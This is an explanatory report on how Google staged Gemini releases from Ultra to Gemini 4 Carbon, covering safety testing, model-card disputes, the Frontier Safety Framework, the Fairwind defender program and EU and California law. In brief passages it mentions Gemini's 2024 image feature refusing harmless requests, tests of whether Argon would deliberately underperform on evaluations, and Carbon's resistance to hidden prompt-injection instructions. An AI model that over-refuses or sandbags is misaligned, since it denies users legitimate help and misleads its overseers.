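| Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 days | Internal and outside red-teaming | Updated technical report, at launch or later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Same day, as "experimental" | None | Internal tests before release | Short model card in April, full report on 17 June |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 20 May 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 73 days | Extra safety evaluations, trusted testers | Model card on 1 August |
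| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | None | Internal tests, early access for the British government and private testers | Model card and safety report in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days | Internal and outside tests, voluntary US government process | Model card and safety report in October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 13 days | Voluntary US government process | Cybersecurity scores on 28 October |

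### The failure of Gemini's image generator

On 22 February 2024, two weeks after Ultra went on sale, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Users who asked for historical scenes had received images such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The feature had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

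The chatbot made these images with Imagen 2, a separate model that Google had added on 1 February, a week before Ultra's release, so the failure is not direct evidence about Ultra's red-teaming. It does count against Google's checks on the chatbot as a product, since ordinary users found the problem within three weeks using simple requests. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in March that the cause was mostly a lack of thorough testing.

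Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Pichai told staff that Google would improve its launch process and red-teaming. Google began restoring images of people in late August, using a newer image model and starting with paying users. The six-month wait was much longer than Ultra's, but it followed a public embarrassment.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also took longer than Ultra to reach the chatbot. Google announced it in February 2024, made it generally available to developers in April and gave it to chatbot subscribers in May. Google said in February it was still working to make the model faster and cheaper to run, so a long gap can have an engineering reason.

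### A written policy on when to wait

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google tests for early signs that a model is nearing one of these levels. If it is, Google prepares tighter security against theft of the model and stronger limits on what users can do with it.

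The second version, from February 2025, came closest to a rule on delaying releases. If a model reached a critical level, Google would make it generally available only after an internal governance body had accepted a written argument that the protections were adequate. The policy therefore tied any delay to a test result instead of requiring one for every new model, and it set no minimum length.

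*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the framework's third version in September 2025. This version added harmful manipulation to the risks covered, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended the review to Google's large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such a model might be dangerous before any customer had it.

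The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer for the newsletter frontierrisk judged it an improvement, partly because it added another set of capability levels and a stricter security standard. But the reviewer found the new governance section thin and wrote that the policy still depended on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Outsiders can now compare a result with a published standard, which they couldn't do when Google released Ultra, but Google still decides whether a model has met it.

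### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), Google had told governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that it would disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and be transparent about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release.

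Google defended the release as experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini products, told TechCrunch in early April that Google used such releases to gather feedback. Doshi said Google had already done safety testing and red-teaming, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. The experimental label did not restrict access much. Subscribers had the model on the first day, and within a week Google had opened it to free users of the chatbot.

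Google published a six-page model card in April, earlier than Doshi had indicated. Fortune reported that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report when the final version came out. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked important results, such as those from red-teaming. He said this suggested that Google had not finished its tests before the release, and perhaps still had not. He also told Fortune that there could be a more innocent explanation, that Google might have finished testing but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model.

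The full report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated 17 June, the day the final version became generally available and 84 days after the first public release. It disclosed that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

The campaign group PauseAI treated the episode as a breach of the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* sets out the case behind an open letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also told TIME that it had given the British institute, by then the AI Security Institute, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release, so the model had less government testing before release than Ultra had.

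The critics have the stronger argument about publication. The Seoul promises would mean little if a company could suspend them by calling a public release an experiment. The evidence that Google skipped its own tests is weaker, because a late model card with little detail is consistent with both of Bankston's explanations.

### Deep Think and Gemini 3

Two months after that release, Google did hold back Deep Think, citing safety. In this mode, Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. When Google announced the first version on 20 May 2025, it said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice, and would let trusted testers try the mode first. It released Deep Think on 1 August to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, which is unrelated to the Ultra model.

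Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* the same day. The company had concluded that the model's knowledge of some stages of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was enough to reach an early-warning threshold, and it added protections as a precaution. Deep Think is a clearer case of caution than Ultra because Google had announced extra tests and their results affected how it released the model. The high cost of running the mode could also explain why so few people got it, but not why the model reached the threshold.

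Google released Gemini 3 Pro in its chatbot, search engine and developer tools on 18 November 2025, the same day it announced the model. It had given the AI Security Institute early access, and it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the private companies that had assessed the model. Google took extra time for safety evaluations of the new Deep Think mode and released it to top-tier subscribers on 4 December, 16 days after the model itself.

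Google also published more than it had in March. It wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones, and it issued a separate report on tests under its safety framework. In that report, Google acknowledged the limits of such tests, calling its estimates of harm from weapons-related misuse "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data to base them on.

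A writer in thezvi, a newsletter on AI, complained that the safety material did not name the institutions that did the outside testing. The writer argued that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic account at the time of release, even if their full reports took longer. Google's launch post had named several testers, but a list of names does not show who tested what or whether any objected.

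Based on what Google has described, Gemini 3 Pro went through more outside testing before release than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released both models without a wait.

### A head start for defenders

On 2 September 2026 Google launched the Fairwind Program, which gives selected organisations early access to models that are good at finding and fixing security flaws. Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, said that the same skill helps attackers, so trusted defenders need an "adaptation window" to repair their systems before attackers can use it. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and makers of widely used software. More than 650 organisations were taking part.

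According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track who uses the model and may not resell it. They may analyse malware or simulate attacks only for defence and academic research.

The programme began with a small model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Four weeks later, Google used the programme for the first release of a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). He wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach" (quoted in Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Outside Google, only Fairwind members could use Argon at first.

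One reason Google gave for the wait was the head start. The other was that it was still strengthening its safeguards against people using Argon for cyberattacks or weapons development, and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported that wider access depended on further testing of performance as well as safety, much as Ultra's had.

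Unfinished safeguards are a reason to delay a release until they are ready, while a head start for defenders is a reason to delay it even if the model has passed every test. To help them act first, defenders also received a version that ordinary customers would not get. Riley reported that Fairwind members and Google's own teams could use Argon without its cyber guardrails. A model that won't write attack code is of limited use to someone who has to check whether a flaw is real. In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) reported Google's statement that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

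On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by two Google safety leads (Dragan and Popa, 2026), presented the company's approach to the model's safety the same day. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for Argon's card, so this time the public did not have to wait months for the documents.

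Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much more than the Ultra report did. It has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and on how well the safeguards resist attempts to get round them. Google also considered whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which would undermine the other results. Google found that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research as a whole, although some parts were becoming automated with humans still involved.

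Argon's wait was 13 days, compared with 64 for Ultra. Google released Ultra first to people who paid for a chatbot, while developers needed an invitation, but it gave Argon to security teams before releasing it to developers and consumers on the same day. Thirteen days is a short time for a hospital or a power company to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs without breaking anything. Flynn wrote that Google's tools could produce a tested fix in minutes instead of weeks, which would help with the repair but not the installation. Google also has a commercial interest, since organisations apply to Fairwind through its cloud sales teams.

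### Carbon and Neon

Google repeated the procedure with its next model. On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. A subset of cyber defenders got it that week, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* by the software directory TrustList, and Google planned to widen access gradually to other Fairwind partners. Google again joined the US government's voluntary process. Everyone else would get Carbon "as soon as possible".

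The scores Google published with the announcement suggest why it put defenders first. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 71.0% on CWE-bench, both security tests, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Google also reported that no attack in one outside company's test hijacked Carbon with instructions hidden in material it was reading. TrustList stresses that Google ran these evaluations itself.

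Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the general release on 10 November. Carbon's wait was 13 days, from a Wednesday to a Tuesday, the same as Argon's. The match looks more like a planned head start than a wait for open-ended tests to finish, since such tests would more likely have taken different lengths of time. However, there are only two cases, and Google could have scheduled its tests to fit the same period.

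Google did not apply the procedure to every Gemini 4 model. It launched Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model, on 18 November and made it available immediately to paying users and developers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Only a security-focused variant went to Fairwind members first, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. By late 2026, then, Google was staging releases according to a model's cybersecurity capabilities.

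### Whether Gemini 4 was a late attempt to catch up

The commercial explanation for Ultra's delay has a parallel in 2026. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) wrote that Gemini 4 came after a long gap in which Google released smaller, cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. In May, Pichai had said the next major model would come in June. Observers expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never appeared. Axios, which published Mills's article, had reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason.

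As with Ultra, Google announced Argon with test scores that put it ahead of its rivals. Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts, according to a VentureBeat count cited by Riley. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the comparison, eight days earlier. As in 2023, anonymous sources disagreed with Google's account. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees found Argon disappointing in internal testing, but Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

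This is good evidence that Google was under pressure to announce something, but it does less to explain the 13 days. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it, and everyone had access within two weeks, which left little time to improve a weak model. If Gemini 4 was late because of its quality, most of that delay probably came before 30 September, when outsiders could not measure it.

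Mills also suggested that people might judge Google's slowness less harshly because of safety problems elsewhere. OpenAI had recently said it was scrapping a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security issues. Google has not announced abandoning any of the models in the table for such a reason.

### What the law now requires

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on reporting safety tests. The US government's process for testing models before release is voluntary, but two later laws impose duties on developers of the most powerful models.

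Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers such as Google to test their models, including by red-teaming, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Google has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies give the regulator a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model.

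California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. The report must summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act does not require outside testing. Neither law sets a minimum waiting period or requires developers to get government approval for a release.

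The California law is directly relevant to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro because it would generally forbid a company to deploy such a model weeks before publishing the report. It exempts models shared mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them. That exemption might cover sharing a model with a small group of testers, but it would be hard to apply to an "experimental" model in a free public chatbot.
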